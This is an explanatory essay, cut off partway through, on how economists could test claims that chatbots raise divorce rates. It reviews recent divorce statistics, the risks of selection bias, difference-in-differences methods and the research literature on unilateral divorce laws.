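# Measuring whether conversational AI changes divorce, marriage and break-up rates

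## The claim that chatbots break up couples, and what it would take to test it

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations. The term covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as AI companions, which are chatbots that people design or use as a friend or romantic partner. Since 2025, journalists and divorce lawyers have said that such software is ending marriages. Testing this claim requires measuring whether the software has changed the number of couples who break up. Economists have estimated how new divorce laws, broadband, mobile phones and television affected marriage and divorce by comparing people whom a change reached with people it reached later or not at all. The outcome to measure here is relationship stability, the chance that an existing couple, married or not, stays together over a given period. Official statistics record only the break-ups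 that end in a court order.

### What journalists and lawyers report

Harrison Dupré, in *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, interviewed more than a dozen people who blame a chatbot for the end of a marriage or long relationship. Nearly all of them were going through a divorce. One husband, who had been with his wife for just under 15 years, said she began having long conversations with ChatGPT about him and their marriage. Quarrels they had settled years earlier came back. He thought the chatbot only repeated back what she told it, which is a complaint about sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. The marriage broke down in about four weeks. He also said the couple had almost split in 2023.

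The lawyers' forecasts come mostly from a November 2025 article in the magazine Wired. The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Relationships Are on the Rise. A Divorce Boom Could Be Next* (2025) includes the article's opening, which introduces Rebecca Palmer, a divorce attorney. She considers spouses with unmet emotional needs the most vulnerable, particularly in marriages that are already struggling. Elizabeth Yang, a family lawyer in California, predicted a boom in divorce filings, according to Futurism. The Express Tribune's summary was that the lawyers were seeing a "measurable rise" in filings where attachment to a chatbot played a significant part. Measuring such a rise would require a count of comparable filings in earlier years, which a lawyer's impression of recent clients does not supply.

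The British platform Divorce Online reported more applications in which clients mentioned a romantic or emotional attachment to an app, according to The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages*. The article also includes cases of chatbots helping couples. The journalist Jessie Hewitson used ChatGPT to soften messages she would otherwise have sent her husband in anger. Emma Bowman and her partner used it as a couple's counsellor and found that it defused some disagreements, though it could be quick to take sides. Divorce lawyers don't see couples who stay together with a chatbot's help, so their caseloads can't show how often this happens.

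### Divorce rates in 2024 and 2025

Jennings (2026), in *Americans saying "I do" slightly more, and divorcing less*, put the US crude divorce rate at 2.3 for 2024, the latest point in a decline that has lasted decades. The crude rate is the number of divorces in a year per 1,000 people in the whole population, children and single adults included. It therefore falls when fewer people are married, even if each marriage is as fragile as before. The refined divorce rate avoids this by counting divorces per 1,000 married people, or per 1,000 married women. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

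crude rate = refined rate × married share of the population

If the refined rate is based on married women, "married share" means married women as a share of the whole population. Jennings calculated that divorces per 1,000 married Americans fell from about 19 in 2008 to about 13 in 2024, so the shrinking married population explains only part of the decline.

In *Refined Divorce Rate in the U.S.*, Westrick-Payne (2025) found 14.2 divorces per 1,000 married women in 2024, with a margin of error of 0.3. The same profile gives a rate of 14.4 for 2023, but a companion table, also by Westrick-Payne (2025), gives 14.1. The rate therefore fell slightly or rose slightly from 2023 to 2024, depending on which 2023 figure is used, and sampling error could account for either change.

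Divorces rose more clearly in Australia. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Marriages and Divorces, Australia* (2026) reports 49,158 divorces in 2025, up 4.1 per cent from 47,216 in 2024. The Bureau's crude rate rose from 2.1 to 2.2, but it counts only people aged 16 and over in the population, so it is not comparable with the American 2.3. The 2025 count is slightly below the 2022 count, and the rate is well below the 2005 rate of 3.3 cited in The New Daily's *Australia's divorce story is changing* (2026).

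The Office for National Statistics (ONS) released its 2024 and 2025 figures for England and Wales together on 23 September 2026. The divorce rate was 8.4 per 1,000 married people in 2025, down from 14.2 in 1993, according to Christian Today's *ONS figures show 'good' outlook for married couples*. Of the couples who married in 2015, 83.7 per cent were still married ten years later. Couples who divorce now do so an average of 13 years after the wedding, up from 8.9 in 1985, according to Forshaw (2026), *The 13-year itch*.

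All the rates above are flows, counts of events during a year. A stock is the number of people in some condition on a given date, such as everyone who is married or divorced. Stocks change slowly because they reflect decades of weddings, divorces and deaths. In England and Wales, married people and civil partners made up 52.3 per cent of adults in 2015 and 51.1 per cent in 2025, according to ONS's *Population estimates by marital status and living arrangements, England and Wales* (2026). A technology that began to end marriages in 2023 would barely have changed that share by now, so its effect would be easier to see in flows.

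The divorce hazard, the probability that a couple still married at the start of a year divorces during it, is the measure closest to the question. A refined rate of 14.2 per 1,000 corresponds to an average hazard of about 1.4 per cent. But hazards differ widely between couples, so a change in who is married can change the average even if no couple's hazard changes. Suppose graduates divorce at 10 per 1,000 a year and everyone else at 18. If graduates go from 30 to 50 per cent of the married population, the refined rate drops from 15.6 to 14.0. Something like this has happened in the United States. Jake Hays of the Pew Research Center told Jennings that more educated people, who tend to marry later and have steadier finances, make up a growing share of married Americans.

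### Why neither a fall nor a rise settles the matter

The long decline has other causes, which could easily hide an effect of AI. If the American crude rate would have dropped to 2.2 without chatbots, then a drop to 2.3 is compatible with tens of thousands of extra divorces, since a tenth of a point is one divorce per 10,000 people in a country of more than 300 million. The American figures also stop at 2024, before the lawyers made their forecasts. And many couples can be miserable even when the divorce rate is low. The New Daily points out that Australian house prices may keep unhappy couples living together because they cannot afford two homes.

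The lawyers' forecast resembles the many predictions of a wave of divorces after the pandemic lockdowns. No such wave came nationally, but Hays told Jennings that researchers cannot know for sure what the rates would have been without the pandemic.

A rise in divorce is just as hard to interpret. In England and Wales, the divorce rate for men rose from 6.7 per 1,000 married men in 2022 to 8.6 in 2023, on the method ONS then used. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so comparing the two years would show a 28 per cent increase after its release. The more likely explanation is the introduction of no-fault divorce on 6 April 2022, which brought a new minimum wait of 20 weeks between the start of proceedings and the application for a final order. The Christian Institute's *Families 'torn in two' as 100,000 couples divorced in 2023* reports that ONS thought the switch might have made the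 2022 figure artificially low.

The Australian rise of 2025 is hard to attribute to chatbots for a different reason. Among marriages that ended in divorce that year, the median time from marriage to separation was 9.4 years, and the median time from marriage to divorce was 13.4 years. The four-year difference between these medians suggests that many of the couples had separated before ChatGPT existed. Divorce rates rose among men over 40 and women over 35, but fell slightly among people aged 25 to 34, who probably use chatbots more. This age pattern counts against AI as the explanation but does not rule it out, since older couples may use chatbots differently.

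### Featuring in a break-up, causing it, and changing the total

The press reports mix questions that need different evidence. One is whether AI featured in a break-up at all. Chat logs and court papers can establish that, and for Harrison Dupré's couples they do. But about 987,000 American women divorced in 2024, and if a fifth of them used a chatbot for anything, nearly 200,000 of those divorces involved a chatbot user. As chatbot use spreads, lawyers would see more such cases each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's decision to divorce.

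It is harder to tell whether AI caused a particular break-up, because that depends on whether the couple would have stayed together otherwise, which nobody can observe. The husband whose marriage nearly ended in 2023 believes, perhaps rightly, that the two good years since then would have continued. Harrison Dupré concedes that some of these partnerships may have been bad, and that the chatbot's advice to leave may have been sound.

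Then there is the question of whether AI changed the number of break-ups in a population. This does not follow from the answer about particular couples. Chatbots could end some marriages and rescue as many others, and the total would not move. They could also bring forward divorces that were coming anyway, in which case the rate would rise for a year or two and then dip as those couples went missing from later years. The quantity to estimate is

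effect = actual divorce rate − counterfactual divorce rate

where the counterfactual is what would have happened to the same population without the technology. The formula means little until someone fills in the population, the period and the kind of AI use. "Married couples in England and Wales in 2025, with AI companions as they were, against the same couples in a 2025 without AI companions" is a question with an answer. If the comparison is with a 2025 that had no conversational AI of any kind, the answer may well be different. A positive number means extra divorces and a negative one means that AI held couples together. For unmarried couples the same subtraction works with separation rates, where anyone has recorded them.

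### Selection

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not fails to provide the counterfactual because of selection. Unhappiness may lead couples to turn to a chatbot. Palmer's remark about struggling marriages is as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that AI harms marriages.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading it can be to compare the divorce rates of couples who consult chatbots and couples who don't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 married couples are in serious trouble. Each year 8 per cent of the troubled couples divorce, as do 0.7 per cent of the other 900, which gives about 14 divorces in all, close to the American rate. Half of the troubled couples and a tenth of the rest ask a chatbot about their marriage, and its replies have no effect. The 140 couples who asked will divorce at a rate of 33 per 1,000, and the 860 who did not will divorce at 11 per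 1,000. A survey would find that couples who consult chatbots divorce about three times as often, but only because troubled couples are more likely to consult them.

Comparing only couples who report the same level of happiness would reduce the problem somewhat but not remove it, because one couple's relationship may be getting worse while the other's is not, which gives that couple more reason to use a chatbot. An experiment that assigned chatbot use at random would break the link between a worsening relationship and chatbot use, but it would have to follow a very large number of couples for years to count divorces.

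### Difference-in-differences

When nobody can run the experiment, economists look for a change that reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the state of people's marriages. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose a phone company gives all its customers in region A a free AI companion at the start of 2025 and offers nothing in region B. The refined divorce rates (again invented) are:

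| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region A, free companion | 15.0 | 14.6 | −0.4 |
| Region B, no offer | 14.0 | 13.2 | −0.8 |

Divorce fell in both regions. In region B it fell by 0.8 per 1,000 married women, and the same fall in region A would have brought its rate to 14.2. The actual rate was 14.6, so the estimated effect of the offer is 0.4 extra divorces per 1,000, or 400 in a region with a million married women. Region A's higher starting rate does not affect the estimate, because the method uses only the changes.

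The figure of 14.2 depends entirely on the assumption that both regions would have changed equally if neither had received the offer, which economists call parallel trends. No data can confirm this assumption, because nobody can observe region A in 2025 without the offer. The assumption would fail, for example, if a researcher compared England and Wales, as the place with ChatGPT, with a country where few people used chatbots and the divorce law had stayed the same. The researcher would then attribute the effects of no-fault divorce to ChatGPT.

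Whether the assumption holds also depends on whether change is measured in points or per cent. Westrick-Payne's state figures for 2024 run from 10.0 in Maine to 20.7 in Oklahoma. If both fell by 5 per cent, Maine would lose 0.5 points and Oklahoma 1.0, and a comparison in points would show an effect of half a point where there was none. Comparing groups that start at similar levels is safer.

With many places and many years, the same calculation becomes a regression:

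rate in place *i*, year *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + error

Here *a*ᵢ is a constant for each place that absorbs its permanent differences from other places, such as religion or a long habit of marrying young. The constant *b*ₜ, one for each year, absorbs shocks that hit every place equally, such as a national recession. These constants are called fixed effects, and a regression with both sets has two-way fixed effects. AIᵢₜ is 1 where and when the technology is available and 0 otherwise, and β is the estimated effect. With two places and two years, β is exactly the 0.4 from the table. Neither set of constants absorbs changes that happen in one place but not another, such as a local factory closure or a new court computer system, and these are the usual source of false results.

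An event study replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each year before and after the change, usually measured against the last year before it. The earlier estimates help check whether the two regions are comparable. If region A was already drifting away from region B in 2022 and 2023, before anyone had the free companion, we have little reason to trust that the two would have moved together in 2025. Flat early estimates are reassuring, but they aren't proof, because something else could still have happened in the same year as the offer. The later estimates show how the effect develops, which is especially useful for divorce. A jump followed by a dip below zero would suggest that the technology brought forward divorces that would have happened anyway, while a lasting rise would suggest that it ended marriages that would otherwise have survived.

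### Research so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated the effect of conversational AI on divorce rates. Economists have begun to apply related designs to AI's other effects at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) estimated that adopting generative AI substantially increases leisure browsing on home devices. They used an instrumental variable, which shifts people's exposure to a technology but can affect the outcome only through that exposure. They measured how households spend time online, and a couple could do that browsing together or alone.

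The closest research on divorce is about online dating. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online* used differences in dating-site and app use between US counties, also with an instrumental variable. In the desktop years, 2002 to 2013, a 1 per cent increase in online dating sessions raised divorce rates by 0.50 per cent. In the app years, 2017 to 2023, a 1 per cent increase in activity lowered them by 0.33 per cent. Since the effect reversed when online dating moved from desktops to phones, an estimate for one kind of chatbot may not apply to another. In the app years online dating also lowered marriage rates, by 0.40 per cent. Marriage and divorce rates could both have fallen because existing couples became more secure, or merely because fewer people had married and could therefore divorce.

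## What unilateral divorce laws did to divorce rates

Unilateral divorce laws let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Economists have tried harder to measure their effect on divorce than that of any other outside influence. American states adopted these laws in different years, mostly in the 1970s, and official counts cover almost every divorce in the country. Researchers have still drawn different conclusions from nearly the same data. They disagree, for example, about how to treat trends and how much weight to give large states, and anyone studying chatbots and divorce would have to make the same choices.

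### The legal change and the Coase theorem

In the 1960s, a spouse who wanted a divorce usually had to prove a serious fault such as adultery or violence. Later, no-fault laws removed the need to prove wrongdoing, and unilateral laws removed the need for the other spouse's agreement. Kneip, Bauer and Reinhold (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Unilateral Divorce Law on Marital Stability*, note that researchers often confuse the two, perhaps because many legislatures introduced them at about the same time. A state can allow no-fault divorce and still require both spouses to agree.

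Between 1968 and 1988, 29 American states went from requiring consent to allowing unilateral divorce. IZA World of Labor's *Should divorce be easier or harder?* reports that the crude divorce rate rose from about two per 1,000 people in 1960 to more than five in 1980. Under a standard argument in economics, the laws should have made no difference to the divorce rate, though it seems obvious that they contributed to the rise.

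The economist Gary Becker applied the Coase theorem to marriage. The theorem holds that if people have clear rights and can bargain freely, the outcome will not depend on who starts out with the right. Suppose a husband would gain the equivalent of $10,000 by leaving and his wife would lose $15,000. If he needs her consent, he would have to offer her at least $15,000, which is more than leaving is worth to him, so he stays. If he can leave on his own, she can offer him something worth between $10,000 and $15,000, such as a move to the city where he wants to work, and he still stays. Now suppose leaving is worth $20,000 to him. The couple divorces under either rule, but he has to pay her to agree only if the law requires her consent. By this argument, the law affects who compensates whom, which can change how spouses treat each other, but it does not affect whether they divorce.

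Kneip and colleagues list several reasons why this bargaining may fail. Spouses may not know how good each other's prospects are outside the marriage. Bargaining can be difficult, particularly where there is violence. Couples also share some benefits that they cannot trade. For example, both parents enjoy living with their children, but neither can give the other some of that enjoyment in return for staying. If this limit on bargaining matters, unilateral divorce should affect couples with children most.

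Wolfers (2005), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?*, a draft of an article that came out in 2006, worked out what would happen if spouses did not bargain at all. In 1960, about a fifth of people in states with consent laws had been through a divorce by age 50. Let *p* be the chance that a given spouse would rather be divorced, and suppose that the husband's wishes are independent of the wife's. Without bargaining, a consent law leads to divorce only when both want one:

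*p*² = 0.20, so *p* ≈ 0.45

A unilateral law leads to divorce when at least one of them wants it:

1 − (1 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.70

The lifetime share of marriages ending in divorce would jump from 20 per cent to about 70 per cent. This figure is very high because it assumes that each spouse's wish to leave is independent of the other's, whereas one spouse's misery tends to make the other miserable too. If husbands and wives always agreed about whether to part, the law would change nothing even without bargaining. The theories therefore allow anything from no effect to a rise of 50 percentage points, so even a rough estimate would be informative.

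### Friedberg's panel of states

Early studies compared people in different states at a single time. Using the same 1979 national survey, the economist Elizabeth Peters found no effect of the laws, while Douglas Allen found one. Their results differed because they allowed for regional differences in divorce in different ways. States that adopted unilateral divorce had had higher divorce rates since at least the mid-1950s, long before the reforms, so anyone who simply compared states would attribute an old difference to the new laws.

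Friedberg (1998), in *Did Unilateral Divorce Raise Divorce Rates?*, dealt with this by following each state from 1968 to 1988. Her regression was

*D*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + β*U*ₛₜ + γₛ*t* + θₛ*t*² + error

Here *D*ₛₜ is the number of divorces per 1,000 people in state *s* and year *t*, and *U*ₛₜ is 1 if the state has unilateral divorce in that year and 0 otherwise. The constants *a*ₛ and *b*ₜ are state and year fixed effects. The terms γₛ*t* and θₛ*t*² allow each state its own straight or curved trend in addition to national changes. They are meant to capture slow changes particular to one state, such as a decline in churchgoing.

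With only the state and year constants, the estimate of β was almost zero. Adding a straight-line trend for each state raised it to 0.447 more divorces per 1,000 people, against an average rate of 4.6. Curved trends gave a similar figure. Friedberg preferred the estimates with trends and concluded that the effect was permanent. She calculated that the divorce rate would have been about 6 per cent lower without the laws, and that they accounted for 17 per cent of its rise between 1968 and 1988. Weaker laws that kept some elements of mutual consent raised divorce by less, as one would expect if the laws were the cause.

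### How the state trends absorbed part of the effect

That conclusion depends entirely on the trends, and Wolfers thought their influence was odd. If leaving them out had hidden a true effect, divorce rates in the reform states must have been falling relative to those in other states when the laws changed. But the gap had, if anything, been widening slightly before the reforms. Legislators are also more likely to make divorce easier when demand for it is growing.

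California illustrates the problem. It introduced unilateral divorce in 1970, so Friedberg's data include only two years before the law and 19 years with it. After removing state and year effects, Wolfers found that California's rate rose sharply following the reform, returned to its old level by about 1980 and spent the next decade below it. The average from 1970 to 1988 was close to the average for 1968 and 1969, so a regression without trends finds no effect. A regression with trends fits a steeply falling line to California, because a spike followed by a slump looks like a long decline. Compared with that line, the rate after 1970 seems high throughout.

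This invented example covers fewer years to simplify the arithmetic. The first row gives a state's divorce rate per 1,000 people minus the rate in states that kept the consent rule. The law takes effect in year 3. The second row gives what that difference would have been without the law, according to a regression with a straight-line trend.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
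| Actual difference | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Implied difference without the law | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.55 | −0.67 | −0.79 |

The actual differences after the law average zero, which is the estimate without a trend. With a trend, the best-fitting line falls by 0.12 a year and the estimated effect of the law is a permanent rise of 0.49, larger than the rise in any single year. This estimate implies that without the law, the state's rate would have fallen to 0.79 below the others by year 8, although years 1 and 2 showed no sign of such a fall.

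Wolfers extended the data back to 1956, so that more than a decade of figures from before most of the reforms could establish each state's trend. He also replaced the single variable for the law with separate variables for its first two years, its third and fourth years, and so on up to 15 years or more, so that these, rather than the state trends, captured how the law's effect changed over time. When he ran Friedberg's specification on the longer data, it still gave the reform states systematically steeper declines than his own specification did.

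Lee and Solon (2011), in *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, reproduced the estimates in Wolfers's published article exactly. In divorces per 1,000 people, they are:

| Years since the law | State and year effects only | With a straight trend for each state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3–4 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5–6 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 7–8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
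| 9–10 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 11–12 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| 13–14 | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| 15 or more | −0.51 | −0.21 |

Adding trends now changes the estimates for the early years much less. Divorce rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 people, or about 4 to 7 per cent of Friedberg's average rate, and the rise ended within about a decade. The negative estimates for later years are much less reliable. With curved trends, Wolfers's long-run estimates were small and positive, and they also changed when he classified the laws differently.

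An extra 0.2 to 0.3 divorces per 1,000 people each year adds up to 2 or 3 per 1,000 over ten years. Each divorce involves two people, so that is 4 to 6 divorced people per 1,000, or about half a percentage point. The calculation without bargaining predicted 50 points. On Wolfers's assumptions about how happiness varies between spouses, about 27 per cent of people were in marriages that one spouse would have left if the other had offered nothing, although the couple were better off together on balance. If the extra divorces involved only half a per cent of people, nearly all of these couples must have come to some arrangement. On these numbers, the Coase prediction is strictly false but much closer than the prediction without bargaining.

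The size of the effect is also a useful benchmark for AI. These laws let either spouse divorce without the other's consent, and they applied to everybody in a state from a known date. If they raised divorce rates by 4 to 7 per cent for a few years, chatbots would need to have a larger effect than these laws to cause a boom in divorce.

### Clearing a backlog and bringing divorces forward

Wolfers explained the temporary rise with a simple model of stocks and flows. A new law applies at once to all existing marriages, and some of those couples already wanted to divorce. In the model, 20 per cent of marriages are bad enough to end in divorce under a consent law, and a unilateral law makes a further 0.4 per cent dissolvable. Each year 20 per cent of couples reassess their marriage and divorce if they find it isn't worth keeping. New marriages replace 2.5 per cent of existing ones each year,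 as older people die.

When the law takes effect, then, 4 in every 1,000 marriages have become newly dissolvable. A fifth of those couples reassess in the first year:

first-year rise = 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 divorces per 1,000 marriages

After that the backlog shrinks. It loses 20 per cent a year to divorce and 2.5 per cent to death, while new weddings add only 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 per 1,000. It settles where the additions equal the losses, at 0.1 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 0.44 per 1,000 marriages. A fifth of those couples still divorce each year:

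lasting rise = 0.20 × 0.44 ≈ 0.09 divorces per 1,000 marriages

The increase shrinks to 0.35 by the fifth year and 0.16 by the tenth. By the same calculation, there would have been 4.4 divorces per 1,000 marriages a year under the old law. The reform therefore raises the divorce rate by 18 per cent in its first year and by 2 per cent in the long run. Treating the first two years as typical would overstate the lasting effect about eightfold.

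All the extra divorces in this model are ones that the old law would have prevented. There are few of them, but they come close together. A shock can also bring forward divorces that were going to happen anyway. If something led 30 per cent of couples in the same population, under the old law, to reassess their marriage in one year, instead of the usual 20 per cent, divorces would jump from 4.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 marriages. They would drop to 4.0 the next year and take several more years to recover. About 2.0 of the 2.2 extra divorces per 1,000 marriages would otherwise have happened in later years. The rest are among couples in which one spouse would have died before they divorced.

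A chatbot that merely prompted people to think about their marriages sooner would produce this pattern. A study that stopped after the first year would find a 50 per cent increase in divorce, and one that ran for 15 years would find almost no increase.

Wolfers's long-run estimates for the American laws were negative, and when he extended the data to 1998, they were still negative a quarter of a century after the reforms. If the laws had only moved divorces from the 1980s into the 1970s, the effect should have worn off by then. He also suggested that high-divorce states may have been returning towards the average. When he compared only states that reformed at some point, using differences in when they reformed, the long-run effect was no longer significantly negative.

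### What the census adds

In *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?* (NBER, 2001), Jonathan Gruber used 40 years of census data to measure how many adults were currently divorced, rather than how many divorced each year. He found that unilateral divorce laws raised an adult's odds of being divorced by 11.6 per cent. This increased the share of adults who were divorced by about one percentage point, roughly twice what the yearly counts would imply even if none of the extra divorcees had remarried.

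Remarriage explains most of the puzzle. Gruber's measure counts people who are divorced on census day, so it can rise if more people divorce or if fewer divorced people remarry. In a 1995 survey of American women aged 25 to 50 who had ever divorced, 49 per cent were currently divorced and 47 per cent had remarried. The censuses of 1960 to 1980 also asked whether people had married more than once, which let Wolfers estimate how many had ever divorced. He found that the laws had no effect on that number. The laws seem to have mainly changed what people did after a divorce. Wolfers cites an estimate by the economist Imran Rasul that remarriage among divorcees fell by a third to a half.

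The census showed no rise in the share of people who had ever divorced, which is consistent with the temporary rise in the yearly divorce counts. Those counts imply that the share should have grown by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points during the 1970s. Wolfers's 95 per cent confidence interval from the census ran from −0.5 to +0.6 points, so the census could not have detected an increase that small.

The laws may also have changed who married. Rasul (2006), in *Marriage Markets and Divorce Laws*, distinguishes a pipeline effect, which raises divorce among couples who married under the old law, from a selection effect, which can lower it among couples who marry under the new one. A marriage that either spouse can leave offers less security, so some less suitable couples may decide not to marry. If the remaining couples are better matched, the long-run divorce rate can end up below its level before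 the reform. Rasul also estimated that the marriage rate fell by 3 to 4 per cent, which by itself slightly lowers the crude divorce rate. When Wolfers used divorces per 1,000 married people instead, the initial rise was a little larger and the later decline weaker.

Shen (2018), in *Marriage, Divorce and Sorting*, found the opposite kind of selection. Shen grouped marriages in 27 states by the year of the wedding and calculated what share had ended after a given number of years. Couples who married after a reform were about 7 per cent more likely to divorce within nine years than couples whom the laws did not affect. Among couples who married before a reform and then lived under it, the increase was only 2 per cent. This suggests that easier divorce encouraged riskier marriages. However, the data leave out California. They also do not link individual weddings to divorces, so a couple who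 married in one state and divorced in another could distort the figures for both.

A change in who marries can move the divorce rate for decades after the initial shock, whichever of them is right about the direction. AI companions could have a similar effect if they made single people more or less willing to marry. To detect this, a study would have to follow couples by wedding year, as Shen did, because a yearly divorce rate mixes old marriages with new ones.

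### Weighting, logarithms and California

When Lee and Solon changed some technical choices in Wolfers's regressions, the temporary rise in divorce became much smaller or vanished. Both Friedberg and Wolfers had weighted each state by its population. Researchers usually do this because the divorce rate in a large state contains less random noise. But if the noise comes from events that affect a whole state, such as a local recession, large states may be no less noisy than small ones, and weighting can make the estimates less precise.

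Lee and Solon therefore repeated the analysis without weights. They also tried it without California, and with the logarithm of the divorce rate, which measures the effect in per cent instead of points. These are the results for the first two years of the law, with the logarithms converted to percentages:

| | No state trends | Straight trends | Curved trends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted, all states | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
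| Weighted, without California | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Unweighted, all states | −0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Weighted, logarithm | −13% | −2% | −2% |
| Unweighted, logarithm | −9% | −2% | −1% |

Leaving out California cuts the weighted estimate by roughly two thirds. The original estimate could still be right. If the law had a larger effect in California than elsewhere, the weighted and unweighted estimates would differ because the weighted one is closer to the effect on the average American and the unweighted one to the effect in the average state. But the national result would then depend heavily on California, and anything else that disturbed marriages there in the early 1970s could also explain it.

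The results in logarithms are more troubling, because Lee and Solon found no sign of a positive effect whichever trends they used. Reform states started with higher divorce rates, and divorce was rising across the country. As with Maine and Oklahoma, states that start at different levels and would have moved in parallel in points would generally not have done so in per cent. The theory of marital bargaining gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

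The precision of the original estimates is also uncertain. A state with an unexpectedly high divorce rate one year usually has one the next year too. In Wolfers's regressions, the unexplained part of a state's divorce rate had a correlation of about 0.9 from one year to the next, but his standard errors treated each year as independent evidence. When Lee and Solon corrected for this, the standard error on the first estimate, 0.27, rose from 0.09 to 0.19, so the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They add that the standard errors shrank again when another econometrician, Timothy Vogelsang, also allowed for correlation between states.

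Lee and Solon concluded that the effect of the laws remains unclear, not that Wolfers was wrong. They also drew the broader lesson that difference-in-differences is most convincing when it looks for a sudden and permanent jump on the date of a change. Letting the effect vary over time and allowing each place its own trend are both sensible, but a regression that does both has trouble distinguishing a slow effect from the place's own trend. This is a problem for research on conversational AI, because people took it up over several years and its effects on a marriage may take several more to appear.

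Lee and Solon point out that even the estimates by Friedberg and Wolfers leave most of the rise in divorce during the 1970s unexplained, so I would not read the dispute as one between a large effect and none.

### Which states changed their laws, and when

Researchers also disagree about when some states adopted unilateral divorce. A state may allow one spouse to divorce alone only after a long separation, or keep its old fault grounds beside the new ones, so researchers have to decide what counts as unilateral divorce. Most studies use Gruber's list, which dates New Mexico's law to 1933 and records no change in Ohio or West Virginia. Shen notes that a later list by the economist Alessandra Voena gives 1973 for New Mexico, 1992 for Ohio and 1984 for West Virginia. The choice matters because data that begin in 1956 allow no before-and-after comparison for a state that has had the law since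 1933. Wolfers tried several classifications and still found a rise in divorce rates in the first decade, but his long-run estimates changed with the classification.

Some states shortened their waiting periods when they introduced unilateral divorce, and anecdotes suggest that some couples delayed divorcing until they could use the new procedure. Part of the early spike may therefore reflect court timetables, much like the jump in England and Wales after the 2022 no-fault reform.

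In *Did unilateral-no-fault divorce laws raise divorce rates?*, Hillman dates unilateral no-fault laws separately from no-fault laws of any kind, and counts 37 states that adopted unilateral laws between 1970 and 1980. The study is one of several that re-estimate the laws' effect on divorce rates with newer methods for laws adopted at different times in different places. Hillman used a stacked regression, which makes a separate comparison for each adoption date and then pools them, and reweighted the comparison states to resemble the adopting ones. Hillman found no lasting or statistically significant effect.

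This makes Friedberg's finding of a permanent increase harder to defend, but it is weaker evidence against a small, temporary increase. If the true effect were 0.25 per 1,000 and the standard error were 0.19, as in Lee and Solon's corrected version of Wolfers's regression, most studies would fail to find a significant effect.

### Western Europe

The European evidence points to a more durable effect. Kneip and Bauer (2007), in *Effects of Different Divorce Probabilities on Female Labor Force Participation and Fertility*, compared 18 countries between 1960 and 2005. When they controlled only for permanent differences between countries, unilateral divorce was associated with 1.0 more divorces per 1,000 people. Adding a trend for each country reduced this to 0.4. When they also controlled for the share of European countries with unilateral divorce each year, as a measure of the wider climate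 of opinion, the estimate for a country's own law fell to 0.19. An effect of that size would account for about an eighth of the rise in divorce in the reforming countries between 1960 and 2000.

Kneip and Bauer interpret the large estimate for the European share as a sign of a "divorce culture" that spread across borders. The evidence for this is thin, because the share rose in all 18 countries at once, so the estimate picks up anything else that changed across Europe in those decades. But if reform in one country does raise divorce in its neighbours, comparing it with them understates the effect of reform, because their divorce rates are also higher than they would have been without it. Wolfers looked for spillovers between American states by controlling for the share of neighbouring states with unilateral divorce. Divorce was lower where more neighbours had the law, possibly because people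 crossed the border to divorce, and the estimated effect of a state's own law hardly changed.

The 2007 regressions use a single variable for the law together with country trends, the combination that caused problems in the American case. Kneip and Bauer later applied Wolfers's approach in *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates in Western Europe?* (2009) and still found a lasting increase, but only when they dated reform by what courts did in practice. They counted a country as having de facto unilateral divorce once a spouse could file alone and expect a court to grant the divorce after meeting conditions such as a period of separation. The formal legal right to divorce unilaterally had no long-run effect.

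Kneip and colleagues later studied the life histories of people aged 50 and over in 11 European countries. They used the date a couple separated instead of the date of the divorce, so court delays did not affect the results. Unilateral divorce raised the risk of a break-up by about 20 per cent, although with only 11 countries the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The effect was twice as large when they compared people who had married at the same age. People married later under the new laws, and later marriages tend to last longer, so selection offset about half of the direct effect, a possibility Rasul's model allows for. The effect was also stronger for couples with children, which fits the argument that parents cannot bargain over everything they share.

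The availability of a chatbot can differ from its use, much as legal rights can differ from court practice. The date when a chatbot became available in a country is easy to find, but it may be a poor guide to when couples there began using it for their relationships. Measuring exposure from the start of actual use would be more accurate, but it would bring back the selection problem.

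## Comparing places that change at different times or by different amounts

American states adopted unilateral divorce in different years, a pattern economists call staggered adoption. Chatbots also spread at different speeds in different places. A study of either might start with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives a single estimate of the effect, β. If the effect changes over time, some of the difference-in-differences comparisons behind β are invalid, and β can be negative even if the law or technology raised the outcome everywhere. For a long time, researchers treated β as a sensible average of these comparisons. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) survey the research on this problem in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They found that 26 of 100 highly cited articles in the *American Economic Review* had used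 such a regression.

### The comparisons inside the regression

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β is a weighted average of all the difference-in-differences estimates comparing a place that adopted between two years with a place whose status did not change between them. Such a comparison is valid under parallel trends if the second place had not adopted by the later year. But the regression also uses places that adopted before the earlier year, because their status did not change either. Kirill Borusyak and Xavier Jaravel named comparisons with these earlier adopters "forbidden comparisons".

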